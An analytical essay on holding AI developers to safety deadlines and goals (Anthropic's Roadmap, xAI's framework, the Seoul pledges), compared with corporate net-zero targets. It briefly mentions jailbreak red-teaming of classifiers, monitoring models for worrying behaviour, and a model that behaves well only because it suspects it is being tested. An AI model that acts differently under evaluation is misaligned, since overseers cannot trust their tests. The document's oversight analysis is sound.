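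Reporting can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Anthropic found the contractor failure, searched 133 million exchanges and published the result. The disclosure drew unflattering coverage, including The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A rival that never checked its contractors' platforms would have had nothing to disclose. In its policy, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk but doesn't specify how much. Requiring a company to state what it checked, even where it found nothing, would make a lack of effort easier to see.

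Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A Risk Report has no such automatic consequence, so the company has less to lose by admitting a danger. But it may also find it easier to proceed despite the danger. Williams and Freund doubt that if Anthropic reported an unacceptable risk and published a justification for releasing the model anyway, it would provoke the reaction that breaking a pause commitment would have caused.

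Reports also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between the August report's coverage date and its publication, so the report didn't have to assess that model. On 5 November, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research, nearly four months after the coverage date and more than six weeks after METR evaluated a newer model, Opus 5.5. thezvi remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

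Publishing full reports more often would reduce the delay but bring back the rushed work that led Anthropic to abandon its three-month testing interval. As a compromise, Anthropic publishes separate analyses between reports. It must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For internal models, it must do so within 30 days of determining that one poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Combining scheduled reports with ones prompted by new models or risks is sensible, but outsiders can't see when the 30 days begin because that depends on Anthropic's own determination.

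## Dated deliverables and their record

A dated deliverable, such as a safety framework promised by 10 February 2025, is a stricter commitment than a reporting date. A company that hasn't produced it by that day has broken its pledge, even if it explains the delay frankly.

Most safety frameworks rely on if-then commitments instead. To judge whether a company kept one, an outsider must first establish that a model has the dangerous ability, which usually depends on the company's own tests, and then work out which safeguard the company owed. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to a dispute of this kind. The coding model was the first that OpenAI classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog non-profit The Midas Project, argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards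 against misalignment under OpenAI's framework, and treats the release as a case of evading the rules.

A fixed deadline, such as 10 February, prevents disputes about whether a pledge has come due, but it may come too late if models improve faster than expected.

### The Seoul deadline

Twenty companies have promised, as signatories to the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework by the summit in France. The original sixteen signed in May 2024 and had almost nine months, until 10 February 2025. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had only days, because the British government added them as signatories on 7 February, according to MLex (2025), a news service on regulation.

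Soon after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what the signatories had published, included frameworks from nine of the original sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published a draft. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR listed both separately. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi had published nothing comparable. Among the four late signatories, only Magic had a framework. Nvidia seems to have been a few weeks late at most, since METR (2025) linked to its framework in March.

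The deadline probably prompted some of this work. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is labelled version 1, February 2025, and xAI's draft bears the date of the deadline itself. The deadline had little effect after it passed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies in December, and Nvidia's was the only addition. None of the original signatories that lacked a framework after the deadline had published one by then. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that eight of the twenty failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese companies.

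Graders who assessed the contents of the frameworks were harsher. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the original sixteen companies had left at least one component of the commitment unfulfilled. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, summarises the same tracker as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short. The ten include Meta, which had published a framework, and Mistral, which had not.

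It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, and the answer is rarely disputed. But the Seoul text doesn't define an adequate threshold for intolerable risk, so whether a framework's thresholds are adequate is a matter of judgement. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The deadline therefore made it easy to identify companies that published nothing, but those that published a weak framework could still claim to have kept their promise.

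### How xAI missed its own date

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a document marked "Draft". In it, xAI (2025) expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development", so it covered none of the models that people were then using. The company also said it planned to release an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025.

xAI (2025) dated the next version 20 August, more than three months late. Nobody needed an auditor or an inside source to establish this, because the dates on the two documents were enough. The promise was also very easy to keep. Any updated version would have counted, even one with minor changes.

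The extra time did not obviously improve the result. The blog ailabwatch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, wrote in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the biggest change from the draft was the loss of its thresholds on evaluations. For the risk that a model escapes control, xAI now required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie when their instructions push them towards a particular conclusion. ailabwatch objects that such a test can't distinguish a model that shares its developers' goals from one that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

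The August version also included a plan to add further thresholds tied to other benchmarks, but this plan had no date, so it cannot be called late.

xAI (2025) dated its following version 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and stated that it complied with the law. One company's record can't prove that legal deadlines work better than voluntary ones. Still, xAI was more than three months late for a date it had chosen and slightly early for one that a legislature had chosen.

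### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a more ambitious attempt to use dates. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to maintain this public list of goals for improving its safeguards, report whether it achieves them and set new ones when it does. The goals cover security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. Anthropic calls them "ambitious, yet achievable" but "not hard commitments", and says it will openly grade its progress towards them.

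Anthropic may change a goal in its Roadmap or the goal's date. It says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company can't achieve it. The full Roadmap goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The public gets a redacted version, partly because details of current protections could help attackers.

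Anthropic publishes the goals mainly to create what it calls a forcing function, a public goal that makes the company coordinate and prioritise to meet it. Many of the goals need several departments to work together, and Anthropic admits in the policy that the work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A manager who wants engineers for a new product would have to explain why Anthropic should miss a published date. The company also hopes other developers will publish similar goals.

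The first version of Anthropic's Roadmap had eight goals, with target dates from 1 April 2026 to 1 July 2027. Anthropic records every change in a log at the top of the Roadmap. As of 24 November 2026, the log had twelve entries, the last five dated 19 October.

| Log entry (2026) | Goal | Original date | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Launch "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met: two projects begun | Anthropic |
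| 2 April | Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met: report finished on 29 March | Anthropic |
| 5 May | Set a follow-up goal on data retention, or announce that there will be none | 11 May 2026 | Follow-up goal dropped | Anthropic |
| 5 May | Moonshot project on a secure research environment, phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | No verdict |
| 8 July | Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met by the company's Advanced AI Framework | Anthropic |
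| 10 July | Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Rule on publishing updates reworded | No verdict |
| 29 July | Secure research environment, phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | Mistyped new date corrected to 30 September | No verdict |
| 19 October | Both moonshot projects | 15 May 2026 (phase 1) and 30 September 2026 (output signing) | "Broadly achieved", with a gap in physical security controls | Anthropic |
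| 19 October | "Leveling up across the board" in security | 1 July 2027 | Data-centre and platform security added | No verdict yet |
| 19 October | Build world-class internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Met early, on 6 October | Anthropic, on its own test |
| 19 October | Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired without a dated successor | Anthropic, with no pass or fail |
| 19 October | Two new policy goals | 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027 | Added | No verdict yet |

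By Anthropic's own account, it has completed four of the eight original goals and retired one. The other three fall due in 2027.

### The goal with a real test

The red-teaming goal is the most convincing success. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block those about chemical or biological weapons, and its bug bounty programme pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways round them. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of the original wording, records that in February 2026 the company promised an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined abilities of everyone in the programme. The company would write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027, because this was a research problem.

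Anthropic then built an automated system and compared it with the human participants in bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. The comparison used the same eight questions on three generations of classifiers, for 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

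This result is stronger evidence than a statement that Anthropic's red-teaming has improved, because Anthropic chose the comparison months in advance and could have lost. Anthropic also reported specific numbers, which a later and fuller account could contradict.

The test was somewhat narrower than the goal, which covered both chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reports results only for its biological weapons classifiers. The best submission on each question is a reasonable measure of what a crowd can do, but hundreds of people may also find many different weaknesses, all of which a defender has to fix. Anthropic chose the questions and judged the submissions. It doesn't explain in its log entry how it scored them, but it plans to publish a longer blog post.

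The other three completed goals are less informative. Anthropic was "highly confident" from the start that it would write the data-retention report and launch the security projects. The report is internal, so outsiders cannot check the company's claim that it is comprehensive. The third goal was to share with policymakers "ambitious policy proposals" for managing the industry's risks, and most serious policy papers from an AI company could satisfy it. Anthropic marked this goal complete a week after the target date but did not say when it had published the framework that fulfilled it.

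### "Broadly achieved"

The moonshot projects show how much discretion a company has when it grades a technical goal. In February, Anthropic promised to begin one to three projects on protecting itself against the world's best-resourced attackers, with further goals and timelines for each, and it chose two.

The first was to explore how Anthropic would work under extreme security. This meant simulating, on a very small scale, isolated networks with limited remote connections and suitable physical protection. Phase 1, due on 15 May, was an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September to concentrate on its wider "leveling up" goal for security. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

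In October Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this project. It had made the inventory, begun using the listed controls, and built prototype environments to test how much they would slow its staff down. But it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work".

An outside judge would probably pass phase 1 and mark the full project as incomplete. Phase 1 required only an inventory and an analysis, and Anthropic went further by building prototypes. The broader project included physical controls, which Anthropic largely left aside. Its log entry also doesn't mention a finished analysis of costs and timelines, although the prototypes would help estimate the costs. The phrase "broadly achieved" covers both the completed and the missing work. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but its archive simply lists the projects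 as completed on 30 September.

The second project was a prototype for "signing" a model's outputs, so that the company can verify which set of weights produced them. This would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered a model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on the systems serving its users, and introduced signing for all its internal traffic. The signing caught one rare, harmless fault. This seems to be what the company promised, except that Anthropic renamed "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it now thinks several methods can give high assurance and that the old name suggests too narrow an approach. The change may be sound engineering, but it also makes the goal easier to meet, because "provable" was the most demanding word in it.

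### Dropped and retired goals

Anthropic offers many customers a guarantee that it won't keep their data, which protects their secrets but makes misuse harder to detect. In February it promised to analyse this problem and set new Roadmap goals based on the analysis. The detailed terms only required the company to publish a new goal, or announce that it wouldn't, within six weeks of finishing the report.

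On 5 May Anthropic announced that it was not setting another dated goal. It had started a major project on retaining data from certain future models, but didn't think a dated goal would help because "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". Anthropic complied with the detailed terms. But outsiders can't see those internal processes, and the case for the Roadmap was that public dates would push the company in ways its ordinary management might not. If internal processes are enough for a major data retention project, Anthropic needs to explain why its other goals need public dates.

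The retired alignment goal matters more. It concerned Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's public description of the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. By 1 October, the company aimed to be keeping the public text up to date, regularly checking a representative sample of its training data against the text, and assessing its models' behaviour. The assessments would use interpretability and thorough red-teaming of the company's arguments that its models are safe, probably using models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

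Anthropic did much of this. It kept the Constitution current and public, and its recent system cards all include evidence from interpretability. It did the red-teaming, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It stopped running the training-data check routinely because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. A later run flagged nothing either.

Dropping a check that duplicates other reviews may be sensible. But a weak check gives the same result as a clean sample, and Anthropic published no test of whether its check could detect a planted problem. The company set itself that kind of test for its alignment assessments.

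Anthropic announced 18 days after the target date that it was retiring the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals work best for alignment. It kept its rule that it will update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. As of 24 November, alignment was the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without a dated goal.

Elsewhere on the same page, Anthropic still expects to be "consistently implementing systematic alignment audits" by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams. It calls this one of the goals "listed above", although it had removed the goal from the list.

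### What outsiders can check

The log and archive meet much of Stelling and colleagues' demand for a record of changes and reasons. Readers can compare each version of a goal with the last and judge Anthropic's description of the difference. In July, for instance, the company said it had "clarified" when it must publish changes to the Constitution. The deadline had been 90 days after an internal update. It is now 90 days after the deployment of a model trained on the update, which gives the company more time because training and deployment come after the text changes.

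The record can also support a company's explanation for a changed date. In late July, Anthropic moved the deadline for phase 1 of its secure research environment from 15 to 30 September and blamed a typing error. An earlier copy of its Roadmap shows 15 September beside the goal, but the 5 May log entry on the same page already gave 30 September, so the explanation is almost certainly true.

Outsiders can't inspect the data-retention report or the secure prototypes, rerun the red-teaming comparison, or tell whether Anthropic would have done the same work without a set date. Employees can see the unredacted Roadmap, so an exaggerated claim would carry some risk inside the company, but the policy doesn't assign anyone outside the company to check the grades.

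It is also hard to apply Anthropic's own rule against weakening goals because it can't achieve them. When the company postponed phase 1 in May, it said it had moved the resources to more valuable security work. That is a respectable reason, but a company with enough staff for only one of two projects could describe its choice as either a new priority or a failure to deliver, and the public evidence would look the same.

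In the archive, Anthropic has marked goals as completed or retired but none as missed, which makes failure harder to see than success. On a strict reading, it missed the alignment goal, because on 1 October the red-teaming was more limited than planned and the data check was no longer routine. Anthropic must discuss missed Roadmap goals in its Risk Reports, so the next report, due by 14 February 2027, should show whether the company thinks a retired goal can also count as missed.

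Anthropic states how confident it is in meeting its goals, a practice other companies could usefully copy. It lets readers distinguish a failure on an experimental goal from a failure on a supposedly easy one. For the model assessments in its alignment goal, Anthropic had moderate confidence in the parts that involved interpretability and high confidence in the rest. The interpretability work went well and the red-teaming fell short, although the company had warned in February that its exercises so far were too limited to count as thorough. There are still too few results to tell whether Anthropic's confidence levels are reliable.

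The Roadmap gives a target date for each goal but no date for reporting whether the goal was met. In October, readers waited 19 days after the deadline to learn what had happened to the moonshot projects. A simple improvement would be for Anthropic to promise to mark every goal as met, partly met or missed within a week of its target date, and post any longer explanation later.

### Two readings of the Roadmap

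Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, calls Anthropic's whole new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He does not object in principle to combining firm commitments with aspirational goals, but he thinks Anthropic has only soft commitments and aspirations, since it can change either at any time. On this view, the distinction between a goal and a commitment matters little, and outsiders have to trust the company. He also wonders whether Anthropic chose the word "goals" to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's similar RAISE Act.

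Mowshowitz also finds the Roadmap's content mostly very high-level, with some good details, and thinks even its ambitious goals don't go far enough. Anthropic ties several of these goals to the point when AI can automate AI research. Mowshowitz thinks the main danger at that point is that capabilities will increase so fast that humans can't control the systems, and that better logs, stronger security and more red-teaming would address secondary dangers. If he is right, Anthropic could be unprepared for the main danger even if it meets every date in the Roadmap.

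Williams and Freund are more favourable, partly because they compare the Roadmap with what it replaced. Anthropic's old policy promised broad standards for more capable models, such as ASL-4, but never clearly defined them or explained in detail how the company would meet them. The Roadmap's goals are nearer and more concrete, which makes it easier to assess whether Anthropic's plans are realistic and how much progress it has made. Williams and Freund hope other companies will adopt roadmaps too. However, they share the worry about trust, since Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest an easy improvement, which is for Anthropic to commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals.

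The two views are compatible. Mowshowitz is asking whether the Roadmap would stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, and it plainly wouldn't, because the company can miss every goal and still train and release models. Williams and Freund are asking whether it tells outsiders more about the company's work and, judging by the log, it does. Without the Roadmap, the public would probably not know that Anthropic had planned a regular check of its training data, let alone that it had stopped running one.

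Anthropic's claim about forcing functions is harder to assess. Its main example is its ASL-3 protections, a package of filters, access controls and security measures that it activated in May 2025 when it launched Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic's policy at the time committed it to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, so a team that fell behind could have delayed a model. Missing a Roadmap goal causes the company some embarrassment. That may be enough to get a report or a prototype finished on time, but perhaps not work that would delay a profitable release. So far, no Roadmap goal has publicly conflicted with such a release.

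### The goals still due

The five current goals have dates between 15 December 2026 and 1 July 2027, and some would be much easier than others for an outsider to judge.

- **15 December 2026:** publish a policy proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, including their funding, access and independence.
- **1 January 2027:** build a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products.
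- **1 January 2027:** move towards an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all critical AI development inside the company and AI that searches them for security threats or worrying behaviour by people or models.
- **15 January 2027:** publish proposals for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why not.
- **1 July 2027:** achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

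The first goal is the easiest to check, because it requires a public proposal covering three named subjects. Anthropic could almost never fail to meet the goal on the pace of development, because publishing an excuse would be enough. Even an excuse would be better than silence, since Anthropic would have to defend its decision in public.

The two goals for 1 January are much vaguer. Anthropic wants its automated investigations to be "effective" but gives no measure, such as the share of known attacks the system must find or how often it may wrongly accuse a customer. It could have followed its red-teaming goal and compared the system with its human investigators on the same cases. The goal of "moving toward" complete monitoring is weaker still, because adding a single new set of records would meet it.

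The security goal covers the most work, but its measure is awkward. A "strong majority" could mean 60% of the list or 90%, and a minor fix counts as much as a vital one unless Anthropic weights them. In October the company added physical security at its data centres and the security of its computing platforms, which makes the list more complete but changes the total used to calculate the majority. Without revealing to attackers how its defences work, Anthropic could settle most of this now by stating how many items are on the list, how many would be enough and which ones it can't leave out.

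The deadline for Anthropic's broad security programme is also a problem. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then. The two goals for 1 January fit that forecast, but the security programme, which is meant to protect model weights and training from attackers, isn't due until July. If Anthropic's earliest date proves right, it could have its most valuable models for several months before it has to finish the programme.

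## Interim targets: the precedent of corporate net-zero pledges

A deadline decades away does little to hold anyone to a pledge. Many companies have promised net-zero emissions by 2050, which means cutting their greenhouse gases as far as possible and removing from the air an amount equal to what remains. Nobody can show before 2050 that a company has broken this promise, and most of the executives who made it will have retired by then. If the company misses an interim target, such as an 18% cut by 2030, the people responsible may still be in their jobs.

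*Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. Many earlier targets expired in 2020, so researchers have been able to count how many companies met them.

In November 2022 a United Nations expert group set out criteria for net-zero pledges in its report *Integrity Matters*. It wanted companies to add targets for 2025, 2030 and 2035, publish a plan and report on their progress every year. It also said a company could not claim to be on course for net zero while investing in new fossil fuel supplies. That last criterion is useful because a company can fail it immediately, before any target year.

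### The rules for a valid target

The main rules for corporate climate targets come from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a British charity. More than 11,000 companies have targets that it has validated, meaning that a reviewer has confirmed that they follow its rules. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) divides a company's emissions into three scopes:

- **Scope 1** covers sources that the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and lorries.
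- **Scope 2** covers the electricity, heat, steam and cooling that it buys.
- **Scope 3** covers the rest of its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products.

The scopes make it harder to hide emissions. If a company closes a factory and buys the same parts from a supplier, its scope 1 emissions fall but its scope 3 emissions rise.

A company measures its emissions cuts against a base year. If it later buys or sells a business, or finds an error in its data, it must recalculate its base-year emissions when the change alters the total for any scope by 5% or more. Otherwise it could meet its target by selling its most polluting plant, which would go on emitting under a new owner.

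In SBTi's standard, the interim targets are called near-term targets, and long-term targets run to 2050 at the latest. Keating's *Net Zero Corporate Standard* reports that the first version, from 2021, required a company to cut its emissions by at least 90% before claiming net zero. SBTi published the second version in June 2026. Companies can use it from early 2027 and must use it for new targets from February 2028. The table draws on SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) and, for the length of the older targets, BSR's *The New SBTi Standard Places Science at the Heart of Corporate Net-Zero*.

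| Rule | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a near-term target | 5 to 10 years | 5 years, or less for a company's first target under this version |
| Base year | A historical year | The latest year with comprehensive data, chosen again for each new target |
| Scopes 1 and 2 | Combined target | Separate targets |
| Approval by the board and a transition plan | No explicit requirement | Required |
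| Outside assurance of base-year data | Not required | Required for larger companies |
| Assessment when the target ends | Not required | Required |

SBTi also sets a deadline for companies to set their targets. Under the first version of its standard, a company first promises in a letter to set targets and then has 24 months to do so, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Consultation on the Draft Standard* explains. A draft of the second version would have cut this to 12 months for larger companies. In the final text, a company first registers with SBTi and may then announce that it intends to set targets.

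The assessment at the end of each target is the most important addition, because the first version mostly tested a company's ambition. Larger companies must now have an independent party check the data behind their progress. But SBTi expects only "best efforts", and a company that misses its target can set a new one if it shows that it used the means available to it. SBTi hasn't yet published the minimum progress it will require. Outside obstacles may affect how a company describes its progress, but SBTi says they cannot change the assessment of whether it met its target. This seems a sensible way to deal with excuses, since a missed target stays on the record.

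Critics think the new version gives companies too much choice. Companies can now set scope 3 targets for emissions, for the share of suppliers with their own climate plans, or for particular activities such as buying steel. NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, warns in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) that validation may no longer distinguish ambitious targets from those that meet only the most basic requirements. In *A potential step forward*, its response to the draft, the institute had also recommended that companies renew their validations every two years instead of every five.

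### The arithmetic of a yearly cut

SBTi's simplest method is a straight line from a company's emissions in the base year to the small amount left at net zero. For scope 3, SBTi puts this residual at about 10% or less of the starting level. Suppose a company emitted 1,000,000 tonnes in 2025 and must reach 100,000 tonnes by 2050. The yearly cut is:

(1,000,000 − 100,000) ÷ 25 = 36,000 tonnes

After five years the company should have cut its emissions by 180,000 tonnes, or 18% of the base-year level, so its 2030 target is 820,000 tonnes. In 2031 anyone can compare that target with the company's published emissions for 2030.

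The company has to state what its percentages refer to. A yearly cut of 36,000 tonnes is 3.6% of the base-year level. If the company instead cut 3.6% of its remaining emissions each year, it would emit about 833,000 tonnes in 2030, close to the target. But in 2050 it would still emit about 400,000 tonnes, four times the permitted amount. A company can therefore come close to its interim target while following a formula that leaves it far from the final goal.

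The choice of base year also affects how demanding a target is. Suppose the same company had emitted 1,100,000 tonnes in 2024, before making an easy cut. With 2024 as the base year and the same 90% cut by 2050, its target for 2030 would be about 872,000 tonnes. The company could advertise a cut of 21% instead of 18%, yet be allowed to emit 52,000 tonnes more. SBTi's new rule prevents this by generally requiring the latest year with comprehensive data. A company may still describe its target relative to an earlier year, but a reviewer must confirm that the two are equivalent.

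Rules about base years can also make targets too strict. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V1.3.1 Method Appendix* (2026) corrects an adjustment that had produced far steeper yearly cuts than companies with base years after 2020 needed to reach net zero by 2050.

Now suppose the company misses its 2030 target and emits 900,000 tonnes. SBTi requires steeper cuts in the next period. To reach 100,000 tonnes by 2050, the company must now cut 40,000 tonnes a year, only slightly more than the original 36,000. However, its emissions will stay above the original line until 2050. If they follow straight lines before and after 2030, the extra emissions add up to 1,000,000 tonnes, as much as the company emitted in the whole base year. The steeper cuts get the company to its 2050 target but don't make up for these extra emissions.

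### What happened to the 2020 targets

The best evidence on whether companies meet such targets comes from *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, Nature Climate Change, 2025). The paper uses companies' responses to CDP, which runs the largest system for disclosing corporate climate data. It includes only targets that ended in 2020, ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. The 1,041 companies with such targets together produced about 5% of the world's annual emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

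Of these companies, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) failed. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on an unmet target before its final result was due, although they kept answering CDP's survey. Jiang and colleagues call these targets "disappeared".

A target may disappear for a good reason. Some companies seem to have replaced theirs with a more ambitious one for a later year. For example, Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) found no mention of Finnair's 2020 target in the airline's financial statements for that year, but Finnair had by then set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. As a group, the companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as those that met their targets. The pandemic explains little, because only 15% of the disappearances happened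 in 2020.

Still, companies probably failed to meet many of the missing targets. Jiang and colleagues could work out the results for companies that had promised to cut total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output or revenue, and 63% of these would have missed their targets. If that share held for all 320 companies, about 200 more would have failed, raising the failure rate from 8.5% to roughly 28%. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how misleading a success rate can be if it leaves out pledges that nobody mentions any more.

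Few companies publicised a failure. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all of them had met their targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that failed. Of those companies, 26 acknowledged the failure, and only 16 used plain words such as "missed". The press covered three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances.

Companies that missed their targets seem to have faced few consequences. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in the companies' share prices over three days around the release of the results, and no significant change in shareholder proposals, in the tone of environmental news about them, or in most of their environmental ratings. One exception was a lower rating from MSCI, a financial data firm, for companies that had missed unambitious targets. With only 88 failures in the sample, the study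 could have missed a small effect. Announcing the same targets had brought companies better press and higher ratings, so a company could benefit from announcing a target and lose almost nothing by missing it.

The three failures in the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted them. Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected, and FedEx's about 4.2% worse, in the days around a headline about the company's failure. Other news could explain both results, but Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish honest companies more than those that hide their failures. FedEx's admission also usefully led to articles on why such targets are hard to meet, including the shortage of sustainable aviation fuel.

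Government pressure didn't clearly help companies meet their targets. Companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a carbon price met theirs less often, mainly because more of the targets disappeared. Dropping a target quietly may be less damaging than missing it in public, or companies elsewhere may report successes of lower quality. Either way, a disclosure rule works better if it requires companies to report on old targets as well as current ones.

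Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies reported their own results, and that those with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than other companies in CDP's data. The real success rate across the economy could therefore be lower. Jiang and colleagues propose fixed dates for announcing results, like those for company earnings, and institutions that track missing targets.

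### The companies marked "commitment removed"

SBTi has a public register of this kind. Trellis' *Microsoft, P&G, Unilever and Walmart among 239 companies to miss net-zero deadline* (2024) reported that in March 2024 SBTi changed the status of 239 companies to "commitment removed". These companies had promised to set net-zero targets but had not submitted them for validation within 24 months. They may still have cut their emissions, and according to Georgia Tech, about 60% of them still had near-term targets. BSR's *1.5°C Targets* gives a total of 284 for that year, but it counts expired commitments rather than companies.

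The companies had some reasonable excuses. About half of those that answered an SBTi survey blamed the difficulty of tackling scope 3 emissions, which depend on suppliers and customers. BSR, a sustainable business organisation, also mentions staff changes and notes that SBTi published its net-zero guidance after some companies had signed up.

The Science Based Targets initiative removed Microsoft's net-zero commitment from its register because Microsoft had not submitted a target by the time it had promised. Microsoft's *On Science Based Targets Initiative’s removal of net zero commitment* (2024) says that the removal "in no way impacts" the company's pursuit of its climate goals, which it had not changed. That may be true, but the register doesn't depend on Microsoft's own view of its progress.

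The label doesn't seem to have brought many companies back. Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* found that only 17 of the 239 had since had a net-zero target validated. Companies can leave a voluntary system when it becomes inconvenient, so a public register can show that a promise has lapsed without getting the company to renew it.

### Pledges since then

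The number of net-zero pledges is still growing, but most of them are weak. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that 90 of 1,245 companies with net-zero targets, or 7%, met its basic criteria for a credible plan. That was twice as many companies as a year earlier, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. More than a quarter of companies planned to remove carbon from the air, but only 4% had a separate target for removal. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of most companies' net-zero targets will be met by cutting emissions.

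Some companies have kept their long-term net-zero pledges but dropped or weakened their interim targets. The Eco-Business article *Companies are not ditching net zero* lists Shell's abandoned 2035 target, BP's abandoned plan to cut oil and gas output by 2030, and weaker near-term goals at Volvo and Air New Zealand. It argues that companies are refining their goals rather than giving up on net zero. But managers have the most reason to remove interim targets, because a company can soon miss them.

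Carbon Market Watch's *Race against the climate clock*, which summarises the 2025 Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, argues that targets for total emissions are no longer enough and that companies also need plans for the specific changes their industries have to make. Part of the problem is measurement. NewClimate Institute's *Transition-specific alignment targets* points out that a company's scope 3 figures may not be comparable from year to year, because its business model and market share change.

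### How far the comparison with AI holds

The climate studies measured emissions, so applying their lessons to AI safety is an inference. It depends on whether AI safety has the features that make it possible to set interim emissions targets along a straight line to 2050.

Greenhouse gases can all be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a company can add a methane leak to the exhaust from its lorries and report one total, even if some of the figures are estimates. AI safety has many measurements, but they can't be added together. If a developer halved the success rate of jailbreaks in the same year that a thief stole its model weights, no total would show whether the overall risk had fallen. The probability of a catastrophe could in principle serve as a common unit, but developers mostly express it in words, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports.

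Emissions also have an accounting standard, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which companies follow to determine what belongs in each scope and which parts of a business count. AI developers have nothing so widely accepted and mostly write their own tests and thresholds. This gap seems easier to close than the first, at least for individual measurements, because several developers could agree on one method of counting security incidents or one set of jailbreak attempts. But unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, a set of jailbreaks goes out of date as attackers find new ones and developers block the old ones.

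Companies that set net-zero targets know roughly where they have to finish, but AI safety has no agreed final state and no date for reaching it. Safeguards that are adequate for this year's model may be inadequate for the next, so a developer could improve them every year and still fall behind. Without a fixed end point, nobody can work out how much progress a company should have made by a given date.

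The last and most serious difference is that partial progress on AI safeguards often achieves little. Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air, so each tonne a company avoids helps a little, and a company that achieves half of its planned cut has done roughly half the good. But if a developer closes half of the routes by which someone could steal its model weights, a competent thief will use one of the others. The developer may have gained very little until it has closed nearly all of them. A missed target may also matter far more than in the climate example, where the shortfall was a known number of tonnes. A single theft or release could do most of the harm, and faster progress in the next period would not reverse it.

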